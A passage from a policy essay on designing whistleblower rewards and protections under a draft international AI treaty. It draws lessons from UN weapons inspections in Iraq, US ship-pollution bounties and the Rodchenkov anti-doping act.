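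- *Asylum.* Governments must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to informants and their families, give them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journey.

Some of these provisions are weak. An informant qualifies only if she acts in good faith and her information is credible, but the article doesn't specify who judges this, so she could not be sure beforehand that she qualified. Her close associates, such as a colleague who copied a document for her, are protected from retaliation but have no right to asylum. A domestic channel is also a poor choice for someone whose own government is violating the treaty. The inspectorate must protect her identity, but the same article requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives.

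Enforcement is the largest gap. If a government imprisoned the engineer, the Executive Council would have to determine that the government had broken the agreement. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself.

Article X also promises "incentives" without naming any. In their notes on a neighbouring article, Scher and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and financial incentives. They are more cautious in their notes on Article X, where they warn that compensation "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

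They had good reason to concentrate on protection. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards system encourages internal reporting but doesn't protect informants from government retaliation. They cite the 1951 Refugee Convention as a basis for asylum, since it protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, though they think it may need a supplement to cover AI whistleblowers. They also cite two American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. An AI treaty would probably need fewer places than either law provided.

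### One case, from tip to payment

Beri and Baker describe a whistleblower programme as a central office that receives, processes and investigates tips and offers incentives such as money or protection. When they wrote, they knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, so much of the procedure has to be worked out from scratch. The draft's inspectorate would have divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and consolidating information, but none for informants, though its director-general could create one.

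Suppose the engineer's unlisted building holds 1,000 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions, these chips could reach the treaty's training limit in about 12 days. Because her government has never declared the site, she has no regular appointment at a reporting office. Staff at the largest suppliers might not have one either. Baker and colleagues note that sending every employee may be impractical at companies such as TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each employ about 100,000 people.

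She therefore writes to the inspectorate from a borrowed computer while travelling. It replies with a long random code, which lets her add details later and claim a reward without giving her name. The officer handling her case asks for checkable facts, such as which substation supplies the building, which company delivered the servers and when they arrived. He refuses any source code or model files.

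The office then tries to confirm her story without involving her. It compares the address with the government's register, though a building that opened in the last 90 days might legitimately be missing. It also looks at satellite images, delivery records and electricity use. If it finds enough, it can request a visit on that evidence and never mention that anyone talked. This could easily take longer than 12 days. The training run might be over by then, but the undeclared cluster would still be a violation that inspectors could find.

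Before requesting the visit, the office has to decide whether she should leave. If she disappears with her family a week before the inspectors arrive, her government will guess who talked. If she stays, she is one of perhaps several dozen people who could have talked. She would probably be safer staying if the request rests on other evidence, and safer leaving if only a few people knew what she reported. In that case she has to leave before the accusation, because her government is unlikely to issue safe-conduct papers afterward.

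The request for an inspection goes to the Executive Council. If the insider's country is the United States or China, its own representative has to consider her tip, so the government may learn about it well before its 24 hours to admit inspectors begin. It could use that time to remove 125 servers. Once the council calls the inspection, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave, but only after they arrive. Both the accused government and the one that requested the inspection must accept the inspectors.

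In another published version of the draft agreement, a majority of the council, rather than a consensus, could approve a challenge inspection. The two rules have the same effect while the council has only two members, because a majority of two is both. In a council of five, the majority rule would let three members send inspectors to a fourth country over its objection. An informant's report would be much more likely to be acted on under the majority rule, but the United States and China may refuse to sign a treaty that includes it.

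If the visit goes ahead and the inspectors find the servers, or find that someone has recently removed them from a hall with power and cooling for 1,000 chips, they report this to the council. The council then decides whether the government broke the treaty and what to do about it. The insider's payment should depend on the inspectors' factual report, because if it depended on the council's decision, her own government could veto it.

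She then claims the money with her code. If she is still in her own country, a large transfer could expose her, so the inspectorate might hold the money in an account abroad until she can leave. Szilard's six-monthly instalments would protect only someone whose government knows she is an informant and has promised to leave her alone. Announcing the payment after a delay, without naming her, would help persuade other insiders that the inspectorate acts on reports.

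### How large should the reward be?

Szilard's $1 million was a fixed sum for any major violation, whereas a share of the penalty would pay some insiders much more than others. The draft agreement doesn't list fines among the council's remedies, but the council can make a violator give up its AI hardware, so the inspectorate could base the reward on the value of the surrendered chips.

The table compares a fixed reward of $2 million with 10 percent of the chips' value at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip. The last column gives the draft's estimates of how easily intelligence services could find each site without help.

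| Hidden H100s | Value of chips | Fixed reward | 10 percent of value | Would intelligence services find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $0.5 million | $2 million | $53,000 | Quite difficult |
| 100 | $3 million | $2 million | $0.3 million | Difficult |
| 1,000 | $31 million | $2 million | $3 million | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | $313 million | $2 million | $31 million | Probably |

A percentage reward pays most for the sites that satellites would probably find anyway, and very little for the small ones that only an insider could expose. A fixed sum gives insiders a better incentive to report small sites, but it also invites fraud. The treaty's limit is 16 H100s, so a swindler could buy 17 for about $530,000, install them in an office and have a friend report them for $2 million.

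A minimum cluster size would make it unprofitable to stage a violation for the reward. If the violator always forfeits the chips, a $2 million reward is safe for clusters of 64 H100s or more, since 64 cost that much. Older chips would be cheaper, so the minimum should probably be higher. Rewards for reporting banned research are harder to protect, because four people with a few computers could stage a forbidden project for almost nothing. The inspectorate might pay less for these reports, or require proof that a company or government had paid for the work.

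If the inspectorate paid more for reports of finished projects than for reports of projects under way, insiders would have a reason to wait. It could instead pay extra for a warning that arrives before a training run ends. It could also pay a smaller second reward to anyone who independently confirms a tip.

### What if the accused state refuses a visit?

If the inspectorate pays only after a visit confirms the claim, a government that can block visits can also stop informants from being paid. Szilard's rule instead assumes that the informant is right until the government proves otherwise. This seems fair for a claim about a building, because an innocent government can let inspectors in, but it is much less fair for a claim about a secret algorithm, because a government cannot prove that it doesn't have one.

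Suppose the reward is $2 million and governments block half of all requested visits. Visits that go ahead confirm 80 percent of true stories and 5 percent of false ones. The table shows what an honest informant and a liar would receive on average under three rules. For the third rule, suppose also that other evidence, such as satellite images and delivery records, would support 60 percent of true stories and 5 percent of false ones.

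| Rule for blocked visits | Honest informant | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | $0.8 million | $50,000 |
| Treat the refusal as proof | $1.8 million | $1.05 million |
| Pay only if other evidence supports the story | $1.4 million | $100,000 |

Treating a refused inspection as proof would be a serious mistake because it would reward liars. A clever liar would do even better than the table suggests by naming a military base that no government would open. Paying on other evidence would keep most of the benefit for honest insiders. But the inspectorate would then have to say, publicly or privately, that it believes a claim it could not check on site, and the accused government would object.

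A partial payment could lower the stakes of the decision. The inspectorate might cover an informant's moving costs, lost wages and legal fees as soon as it judged her tip credible, and pay the main reward only if the tip was confirmed. She would then have some compensation even if her case stalled.

### Who should pay, and who should qualify?

Szilard wanted the accused government to pay the reward. That would make cheating slightly more expensive, but a government that is hiding a data centre is unlikely to pay $1 million promptly when an international body asks. Under the draft agreement, the members of the Executive Council would fund the inspectorate and adopt its budget by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block the money for rewards in any year, perhaps just as its own engineers were starting to report violations.

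A fund that the parties filled before the treaty took effect would avoid both problems. Even if inspectors used all 20 permitted visits in each country and every visit confirmed a tip that earned $2 million, rewards would cost only $80 million a year, about the price of 2,600 H100s. The parties could agree to replenish the fund automatically, with the violator repaying whatever its case had cost.

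The hardest question may be whether to pay people for reporting a violation they helped commit. Nearly every insider has helped to some degree, as the engineer did by keeping the secret cluster's network running. Article X makes no exception for participants, and its ban on criminal action against whistleblowers would give them immunity. Yet the same agreement requires governments to punish banned research, and Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A researcher who regretted joining such a project would want to know which rule applied to him before coming forward.

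If people who took part in a violation could not claim rewards, the inspectorate would hear mostly from delivery drivers and guards. If everyone could, the director of a secret project might run it for two years on salary and then collect $2 million for exposing it. A reasonable middle course would be to protect everyone who reports in good faith, pay ordinary staff in full, and pay nothing to those who ordered the violation or recruited others to it. A director who wanted to confess would still get asylum for himself and his family, which may matter more to him than the money.

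## Could an inspectorate that pays insiders stay neutral?

An inspectorate that offered money and asylum for evidence of violations would be doing part of an intelligence service's job. To stay neutral, it would have to treat every party to the treaty alike and keep any one of them from using it against the others. Insiders would also have to believe it was neutral. An engineer who expects her report to reach a foreign spy agency, or her own country's security ministry, gains little by choosing the inspectorate over a rival government's bounty.

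Before the 2003 war, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq offered scientists a safe place to talk rather than a reward, but the offer raised many of the same difficulties.

### The offer of interviews abroad

In November 2002 the UN Security Council passed resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq after a four-year absence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear weapons work, and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the resolution let the commission alone decide whether to interview Iraqis inside or outside the country, and with or without government observers. Scientists who went abroad could take their families.

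The American government pressed the inspectors to use this power. It had identified more than 500 weapons specialists and hoped to reach five or six key people in each of four fields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned*. It planned to summon scientists repeatedly, some alone and others in groups of up to 50, so that Saddam Hussein's government could not tell who had talked. Some officials wanted the inspectors to remove experts from Iraq by force if they would not leave voluntarily, as Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists*.

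Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, refused. "We are not serving as a defection agency," he said, and added that his team was "in nobody's pocket".

*Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, from Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, reports that in November 2002 Blix called defectors a very important source and said he understood the need for interviews abroad, because Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated some people in earlier interviews. His doubts were practical. He did not see how to take people out of Iraq if the government would not let them go. He also told PBS that once a scientist left, the government would probably go to his workplace and destroy whatever he had worked on.

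Finding a host country was difficult too. Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum, according to TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*. Britain and the United States had offered to take the scientists, so a scientist who accepted the UN's invitation might have ended up depending on the two governments threatening his country with war. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said he would interview scientists abroad only if assured that they could get asylum or return home safely, according to the IAEA (2002). The agency settled those guarantees shortly before inspections stopped in March 2003, too late to use them.

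### How many scientists spoke alone

Most Iraqi scientists did not want to talk to UN inspectors without a witness. None of UNMOVIC's first 13 requests for a private interview led to one, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. In January 2003 Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept, and three who had refused changed their minds just before the next round of talks. Blix told the Security Council that by 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and 10 had agreed, seven of them in the previous week.

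Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that, in total, 14 of the 54 private interviews requested took place. UNMOVIC carried out 731 site inspections in the same period.

The IAEA had a similar experience in Iraq. According to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the agency interviewed 17 people at places of its own choosing. They at first refused to speak without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if someone taped the conversation. Only two spoke in private without a recording. The agency had interviewed three exiles abroad but had not yet taken any Iraqi scientist out of the country.

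Most of the people who refused probably had nothing incriminating to reveal, since Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programmes. An observer or a tape would have been useful even to a scientist with no secret, because it gave him proof that he had said nothing disloyal. People began to agree only after Iraq promised to encourage them, which suggests that the government's attitude mattered more than the scientists' own wishes.

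A government that can get people who refused interviews to accept them can probably influence their answers too. Blix said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (June 2003) that the regime had "cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews". The IAEA still found most of its interviews a significant help. Together with a staff list from Iraq, they showed that fewer than a third of the scientists who had worked on uranium centrifuges remained at the company that succeeded their group. Interviews under an AI treaty could similarly help confirm that a research team had broken up.

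An invitation to an interview could endanger a scientist, because Iraq could take his selection as a sign that he was ready to cooperate. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, said that talking to scientists with government minders present was meaningless and that talking without them was "an endangerment". The American plan to invite large groups would have reduced this danger. Other things being equal, if one member of a group reveals a secret, each member has a 20 percent chance of being the source in a group of five and a 2 percent chance in a group of 50. Baker and colleagues apply the same logic when they propose that all relevant staff at an AI project visit the inspectors.

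A published reward would also avoid singling anyone out, because the inspectorate would wait for informants to come forward instead of choosing whom to approach. In that respect it would be safer than the Iraqi interviews and less like the agency Blix refused to run. But a cash offer gives people a stronger reason to leave than an invitation to talk does, so a government that resented the interviews would probably resent the reward more.

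### Why a scientist might prefer the UN to the CIA

While Washington was urging the UN to take scientists abroad, the CIA ran its own programme to encourage defections. In May 2002, months before inspections resumed, an Iraqi delegation travelled to New York to negotiate the inspectors' return. One member was Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, whom many regarded as the father of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. American officials in Jordan questioned him for several hours before giving him a visa. Iraqi diplomats later told the UN that the Americans had offered him and others money to defect, according to *U.S. Courted Top Iraqi Official for Defection* (Lynch, 2002).

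The allegation came from Iraq, which had an interest in making the United States look disruptive, and the CIA declined to comment. But Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, took it seriously enough to move the next talks to Vienna. When Jaffar reached New York, he accused UN officials of falsifying reports and insulted one of them. Some people in the room thought he was showing his government that he did not intend to defect. If they were right, one government's recruitment attempt had made an expert less willing to talk openly with the inspectors.

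An American official thought a neutral channel would attract people the CIA could not. "Iraqi scientists are not going to go to the CIA," he told the Los Angeles Times. He said those who did would be finished as Iraqis, but those who wanted to help rebuild the country could go to the UN and say they had not betrayed it.

The claim is plausible, but it is one anonymous official's guess, and his government was trying to persuade the UN to do the job. The record of what Iraqis did is mixed. In the early 1990s, two arms specialists slipped notes to UN inspectors offering to talk, and nothing came of either offer. But the CIA had debriefed most of the Iraqis who defected, perhaps because they preferred the Americans or because only a government could give them somewhere to live.

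An AI engineer who hopes to return home, or who cares what her colleagues think of her, has the same reason to prefer an inspectorate. She would lose that reason if she believed the inspectorate was working for a foreign government.

### What espionage cost the inspectors

Iraqis had good grounds for that suspicion. An earlier body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had inspected the country from 1991 to 1998. National governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and paid their salaries, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. Inspectors, often in teams of 50 or more, gathered at an American base in Bahrain for briefings before entering Iraq and returned there afterwards to report what they had seen.

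Some UN weapons inspectors in Iraq were also intelligence officers. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that he did not know how often this happened, but that it "certainly happened". The press reported on it in early 1999, in articles excerpted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. In January, the Washington Post reported that Annan had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that UN inspectors had helped to collect eavesdropping intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. In March, the paper reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that his inspectors were spies.

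The revelations came after the inspectors had left in December 1998, so they did not end the inspections. But Blix said the revelations discredited all of UNSCOM and were one reason the Security Council wanted a new agency. That agency, UNMOVIC, had to prove it was different. The UN employed its inspectors directly, and they travelled through Cyprus instead of the American base. Under a rule Blix summed up as "the traffic is one way", national intelligence agencies could tell UNMOVIC where to look but would get nothing in exchange.

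Even so, Blix admitted when his team arrived in Baghdad that he could not rule out spies among them, and said he would order any off the team. Susan Wright, an expert on biological weapons, warned that if the Iraqis detected espionage again, cooperating would expose their defences, while resisting could give the United States a reason to attack. *Seeking the Truth*, by the journalist Bonnie Azab Powell (2004), reports that Blix thought Saddam Hussein had a valid fear that inspectors would tell foreign agencies about his conventional weapons, making them easy targets later.

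Independence also had drawbacks. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, supported Blix's efforts to keep the inspectors impartial but argued against a ban on two-way information sharing with governments. Earlier inspectors had routinely asked supplier countries for more information about suspicious equipment, and governments could use the inspectors' findings to prosecute illegal exporters.

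States may also hold back secrets from an agency they do not control. In April 2003, American officials worried about letting UNMOVIC inspectors handle sensitive intelligence on weapons networks outside Iraq, according to the Iraq Inquiry. By February 2003, however, about a dozen countries had already given UNMOVIC potentially relevant information, and the commission had used much of it in its inspections.

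An AI inspectorate could protect informants by applying the one-way rule to what they say but not to physical evidence. If its staff found a cluster of smuggled chips, they could send the serial numbers to the countries that made and sold the chips, which would help to trace the smugglers. They would not need to share what an informant had said about the cluster.

### Using intelligence from interested governments

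The IAEA depends on national governments for some of its best leads. Scher and colleagues note that the agency used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Intelligence also led it to seek a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production.

Governments that supply evidence have their own interests, and some of what they supply is false. Several states gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The agency analysed them, consulted outside experts and told the Security Council that they were forgeries. It could do this because it had the expertise to check the documents and did not answer to the governments that had supplied them. An AI inspectorate would need the same freedom to reject a paid informant's story, even if a powerful member state wanted it to be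 true.

Relying on one country's intelligence to investigate another makes it easier for the accused country to say that the inspectors work for its enemies. An attack on inspected sites would make the accusation more persuasive. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States bombed some of them nine days later. A government in Iran's position could reasonably ask whether the inspectors' information had reached the attackers, even if the attackers had relied entirely on their own spies.

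The AI draft would make this suspicion hard to avoid. If a country seemed about to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement, Article XII would allow other parties to seize its chips, sabotage its data centres or bomb them as a last resort. The draft would require chips to be kept at declared sites, partly so that they would be easier to disable. The register that governments submit to show good faith would therefore also list potential targets.

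An engineer thinking of reporting a secret site would have to consider whether her tip might lead to an attack on her colleagues. Fiorin found that people sometimes report less when someone pays them to harm others, and the possibility of an airstrike would presumably strengthen that reluctance. The inspectorate could truthfully tell her that an attack should come only after diplomacy and sanctions had failed, but it could not promise that no government would launch one.

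### Could an informant be safe under the AI draft?

The AI draft addresses distrust by requiring the inspectorate to give both the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", and it explicitly bars the inspectorate from filtering or withholding anything. Each country would run its own independent verification effort.

Equal sharing makes sense because neither country would trust an international staff to decide which evidence of cheating it should see. It would also address part of what went wrong with UNSCOM, since neither government could secretly obtain more from the inspectorate than the other.

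But the rule is much more dangerous for informants than the UNSCOM leaks were. Those leaks reached Iraq's adversaries, so an Iraqi scientist who talked to an inspector had less to fear from the leaks than from his own government. Under the AI draft, an American or Chinese informant's report would go to her own government, which may be the one breaking the treaty.

The draft also requires the inspectorate to protect an informant's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but does not specify which provision prevails. The inspectorate's lawyers could argue that the sharing rule covers only information relevant to compliance, which includes the location of a secret cluster but not the engineer's name. However, "all information" would ordinarily include a name, so the opposite reading is at least as natural. The engineer should not have to risk prison on the outcome of that argument.

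Removing her name might not hide her identity anyway. Suppose 200 people work at the site and her report contains three details, each known to a fifth of them. If knowing one detail did not make a person more likely to know the others, about 40 people would know the first, eight would know the first two, and one or two would know all three. In practice the same senior staff would know several details, so there would be more suspects. But a security service could narrow the list by checking who had recently travelled or behaved oddly.

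The danger to an informant would depend on who was responsible for the violation. If an American company had hidden a training run from the American government, officials might welcome the report and protect the engineer who made it. If the government had ordered the run, it would learn through the sharing rule that somebody had talked. An informant from a country outside the Executive Council would be safer unless her government was close to the United States or China.

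The sharing rule also weakens the distinction between a reward from the inspectorate and one from a rival government. If everything a Chinese engineer told the inspectorate also reached American intelligence, China's government could describe her reward as an American bounty paid through an international office. She could no longer tell herself that she wasn't helping a foreign government. An American engineer would have the same problem if her reports reached Chinese intelligence.

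Other parts of the draft repeat arrangements that failed in Iraq. The draft suggests that the United States and China interview former AI researchers, and that the researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". An official in the room would discourage a researcher from reporting his own government, as officials did in Baghdad. The draft also suggests that the two countries provide auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. UNSCOM showed that staff who answer to a government may collect information for it. Each country could watch the other's auditors, but a worried employee would have no neutral person to approach.

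### What would make the channel safer?

The inspectorate could not share informants' names if a separate, legally independent office took their reports and withheld the names. That office would keep the original messages and verify that a returning informant is the same person. It would give the inspectorate a summary of where the suspected violation was, what kind it was, how many independent sources had reported it and what other evidence supported their reports. The inspectorate would still send the United States and China everything it had, including the full results of any visit.

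Under the "third party rule" used by intelligence services, which Scher and colleagues mention as a way to protect secrets, an agency that receives information from another needs that agency's permission to pass it on. The treaty could give informants similar control over details that might identify them. This control should explicitly override the duty to share, because otherwise either government could accuse the separate office of evading the treaty.

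Both governments might suspect the office of inventing tips, hiding them or, as American officials did with Curveball's claims, overstating the evidence for them. Reviewers from countries with no stake in a case could read the original messages and check that the summary was fair. A false summary would do limited damage if it could only justify a visit, since inspectors would still have to find evidence of a violation. But a short summary would be less persuasive than the original messages, and a government that wanted to block the visit could complain that the evidence was too vague.

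When the details matter, the office could delay sharing them. The draft sets no deadline for sharing information, so the treaty could let the office withhold the full statement until the informant and her family were abroad. She would have to leave quickly and discreetly, because a government that noticed her departure could remove evidence before inspectors arrived. Saddam Hussein's government had sent a team to move research and eliminate evidence after past defections. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on Iraq at the White House, thought inspectors would have to reach a site within 24 to 48 hours of a defection. They might have even less time to reach a hall of servers.

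A third-country host would therefore need to promise more than a meeting room, which Cyprus offered while Britain and the United States made the offer of asylum. Before any informant comes forward, an AI treaty should settle who would issue the visas, accept the families and pay for their security. The separate office could be in one of the host countries, with legal immunity for its records. The United States or China could put pressure on a small host, so it would be safer to have several, preferably including some that are not close allies of either.

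Staffing rules could remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. The inspectorate could employ its staff directly, as UNMOVIC did, instead of borrowing them from governments. It could exclude anyone who had recently worked for an intelligence service, and bar nationals of the accused country and its main rival from handling a case. Staff who leaked an insider's name could face criminal penalties, as IAEA staff do for disclosing confidential information.

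These rules would be awkward for an AI inspectorate, because many of the people who understand large training runs are American or Chinese. The inspectorate could let them assess technical claims without telling them who made the report. Limiting how many people know an informant's name would matter more than vetting them perfectly. If each person who knew the name had a 1 percent chance of passing it to a government, the chance of a leak would be 5 percent with five such people and 39 percent with 50.

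The separate office should also pay the reward, because if the inspectorate paid it soon after a successful visit, the Executive Council would know that an informant existed. If the office published only yearly totals, the council would learn less.

### Would the offer favour one side?

An inspectorate could apply the same rules to everyone and still receive far more reports about one country than another. American companies credit about four times as many people on leading AI models as Chinese ones do, and Americans can probably contact a foreign organisation with less risk. A $2 million reward might tempt workers more in China, where wages are lower, but that may not be enough to even out the number of reports.

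Suppose 1,000 Americans and 250 Chinese people know about violations in their own countries. If each American has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting in a year and each Chinese person has a 0.05 percent chance, the inspectorate would receive about two reports a year from the United States and one every eight years from China. American officials might conclude that the scheme mainly exposed their own side. If China's projects were larger or its staff more discontented, the imbalance could just as easily run the other way, and Chinese officials would make the same complaint.

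Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that some people had criticised the IAEA for spending more time on Canada than on Libya. The agency replied that police may concentrate on crime-ridden areas, but international inspectors are more like airport security staff, who examine everyone in the same way. Blix conceded that this approach had been too mechanical, and that inspectors should also consider how open and orderly a country was as a whole.

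A reward would push an AI inspectorate towards the police model, because inspectors would go wherever people talked. The inspectorate could compensate by making as many routine inspections of declared sites in a country with few informants as in one with many. The draft's cap on challenge inspections would also stop a large number of tips from overwhelming one party.

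## Have national rewards strengthened international rules elsewhere?

Szilard's scheme was never adopted, so evidence about rewards and treaties has to come from what single governments have done. The United States pays crew members who expose polluting ships and people who help to catch war criminals. It also has a law that protects informants who expose doping in sport. In all three fields, one country enforces international rules with its own money or courts. This has worked well against ship pollution, but its effect on war crimes is hard to measure, and in sport it has caused a long dispute.

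### Ships that falsify their records

In 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon spilled nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil off Cornwall, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?* Governments then negotiated MARPOL, a convention that limits what ships may discharge. Oily water collects in a ship's bilge, the lowest part of the hull. Crews must clean this water before pumping it overboard and log the discharge in an Oil Record Book. Some crews instead pump it straight into the sea through a bypass known as a "magic pipe" and leave the discharge out of the book.

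Almost nobody outside the crew can see these violations, and the US Justice Department told one court that they are "extremely difficult to uncover" unless crew members come forward. It told another court that very few other countries have any record of prosecuting deliberate violations. Both filings appear in Kohn's *Maritime Whistleblowers* (2019), a presentation by a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

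American law gives ships' crews a financial incentive to report violations. Knowingly breaking MARPOL is a felony, and a court may give up to half the fine to whoever provided "information leading to conviction", according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018). The law covers American ships and any foreign ship in American waters or ports. Prosecutors often charge the company with keeping a false Oil Record Book rather than with the dumping itself, which may have happened far out at sea.

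Emmanuel Nestal, a crew member on the Diamond Queen, gave the Coast Guard photographs and videos of a pumping system that someone had altered to empty the bilge tank into the sea. He also pointed out a valve in a place inspectors don't normally check and handed over a falsified log of tank levels. Other crew members confirmed his account. The ship's company, Misuga Kaiun, was fined $1.5 million, and prosecutors asked the judge, who sets the reward, to give Nestal the maximum of $750,000.

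In *United States of America vs. Misuga Kaiun Co. Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2020), the judge gave Nestal $375,000. He explained that Nestal had taken part in the dumping, that others had also cooperated, and that the company had promised not to retaliate. He wanted to reward Nestal without giving him "a windfall". An inspectorate could likewise pay an engineer who had worked on a secret AI project less than the maximum, rather than nothing.

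### How much the crews' tips contributed

Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) reports a law firm's count of 100 prosecutions under the ship-pollution law between 1993 and 2017. The firm credited informants with 76 of them. Penalties totaled more than $270 million, and courts paid 206 informants more than $33 million, or about $160,000 each. In 70 percent of cases the informants came from outside the United States, including from the Philippines, Greece and Venezuela.

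The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in a high figure. The Justice Department estimated that tips led to more than half of the prosecutions over oily water, according to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012). Even by this lower estimate, American enforcement would shrink a great deal without informants. But a count of prosecutions doesn't measure how many ships still dump oil undetected, or how many crew members would have reported it without a reward.

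If all 206 informants belonged to the 76 cases, there were nearly three per case on average. Corroboration would be rarer in a secret AI project than on a ship, where the Coast Guard can interview the whole crew as soon as one person talks. Inspectors inside a data centre could interview its staff in the same way, but a foreign government that had paid one engineer for information could not.

Crew members can also supply evidence that doesn't depend on their honesty. In one case, a video, the magic pipe and the engine room's logs corroborated what four of them said, according to the court's *Reederei Order* (2020). The *Chartworld Whistleblower Award* (2021) describes another informant, interviewed about five times, who gave inconsistent or inaccurate answers when the Coast Guard first interviewed him but described the chief engineer's instructions in later interviews. An inspectorate that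 dismissed a frightened engineer after one bad interview could lose a good source.

A sailor can reach the authorities more easily than an engineer at a secret data centre could. In 2007 twelve people who exposed Overseas Shipholding Group received $437,500 each. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a ship's engineer whom the company was sending home to the Philippines contacted the Coast Guard with the help of a hotel night clerk in North Carolina. Their ship had already brought these informants to or near the United States, whereas the staff of a secret data centre usually stay where it is.

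### How shipowners and flag states responded

Shipping lawyers and managers have complained that the awards encourage delay. Instead of telling the company, some crew members collect evidence for months and hand it over at the next American port, "often times allowing pollution to continue" (Maritime Logistics Professional, 2012). The same article criticizes the law for setting no standards for the size of awards.

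Rewards for AI insiders could encourage the same delay, especially under a national bounty, because an insider who must escape before claiming the money will first collect as much evidence as she can. But crews don't always bypass their employers. In a 2025 case against V.Ships Norway, crew members first reported problems to the ship's manager, and another crew member later gave evidence to Coast Guard inspectors (The Maritime Executive, *Ship Manager Fined $2M for MARPOL Offense After Crew Provides Evidence*, 2025).

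It is less clear how flag states, the countries where ships are registered, have responded. Foreign registration has not stopped American prosecutors. A crew member of the Gannet Bulker, registered in the Marshall Islands, used social media to report an illegal discharge near New Orleans to the Coast Guard. The chief engineer went to prison for a year and a day, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al*.

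Flag states have several reasons to tolerate these American prosecutions. The ships enter American ports voluntarily, the defendants are companies and their officers, and a court examines the evidence before anyone is paid. The law also applies to American companies such as Overseas Shipholding Group, whose $37 million fine was then the largest for deliberate pollution by a ship. That case would have weakened any foreign government's complaint of American bias.

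### Doping and the dispute over who may enforce the rules

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees a shared anti-doping code for sport, but national laboratories and agencies do much of the testing. In Russia, some of the testers were helping athletes cheat. Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for the Russian anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, described this in a German television documentary in 2014.

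Grigory Rodchenkov ran the Moscow laboratory that tested samples for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. He and his colleagues devised a system in which FSB officers disguised as plumbers and maintenance workers entered the laboratory at night and removed samples (Cwiklinski 2023, *Hurdles to the Effective Administration of the Rodchenkov Anti Doping Act*). A government with a secret AI project could try something similar if its own technicians serviced the inspectorate's cameras, and a participant might be the only person able to expose it.

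WADA's code allows shorter bans for athletes or coaches who have broken the rules but give "substantial assistance" in exposing others. It is less clear whether the agency can also pay informants. A shorter ban is valuable to an athlete and costs the agency nothing, but it would not benefit an official such as Stepanov, who had no ban to reduce.

In 2020 the US Congress passed the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which makes it a crime to conspire to dope athletes at major international competitions. American prosecutors can bring charges even when the conspiracy took place abroad. The act protects informants but doesn't reward them, so it can show the effects of national enforcement but not of rewards.

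WADA welcomed the protection for informants, and WADA also approved of a provision for American law enforcement to share information with the country's anti-doping agency. It objected strongly to the act's reach. In a statement after the Senate vote, WADA (2020) gave three main reasons:

- One country's criminal law would overlap with the shared code and damage cooperation between countries.
- Other countries might copy the act and use it against Americans, sometimes for political reasons.
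- Informants would risk prosecution, which could prevent deals for substantial assistance.

The point about informants is the most relevant to AI. A coach who could get a shorter ban by confessing to WADA will probably keep quiet if his confession could also send him to an American prison. An AI insider would face the same risk if the inspectorate promised her immunity but a national law still treated her work on the project as a crime. A country that passed such a law would need to make its prosecutors honour the inspectorate's promises.

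WADA's president, Witold Banka, also asked why the act left out American professional and college leagues, and why the US should impose it on everyone else if it was "not good enough for American sports" (Sport Resolutions, *US Senate passes Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act but WADA expresses concern*). Nearly half a million athletes compete in American college sport alone. The CEADO, a group of Central European anti-doping bodies, shared WADA's concerns and pointed out that no country had claimed such powers over foreign doping before.

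Rodchenkov's lawyer, Jim Walden, replied that earlier laws of this kind had not always been popular "with corrupt nations", according to NBC Sports. An American official threatened that cooperation would suffer if WADA used American contributions to undermine American legislation. The inspectorate in the 2025 AI draft could face the same pressure from its two main funders.

### What has happened since the act passed

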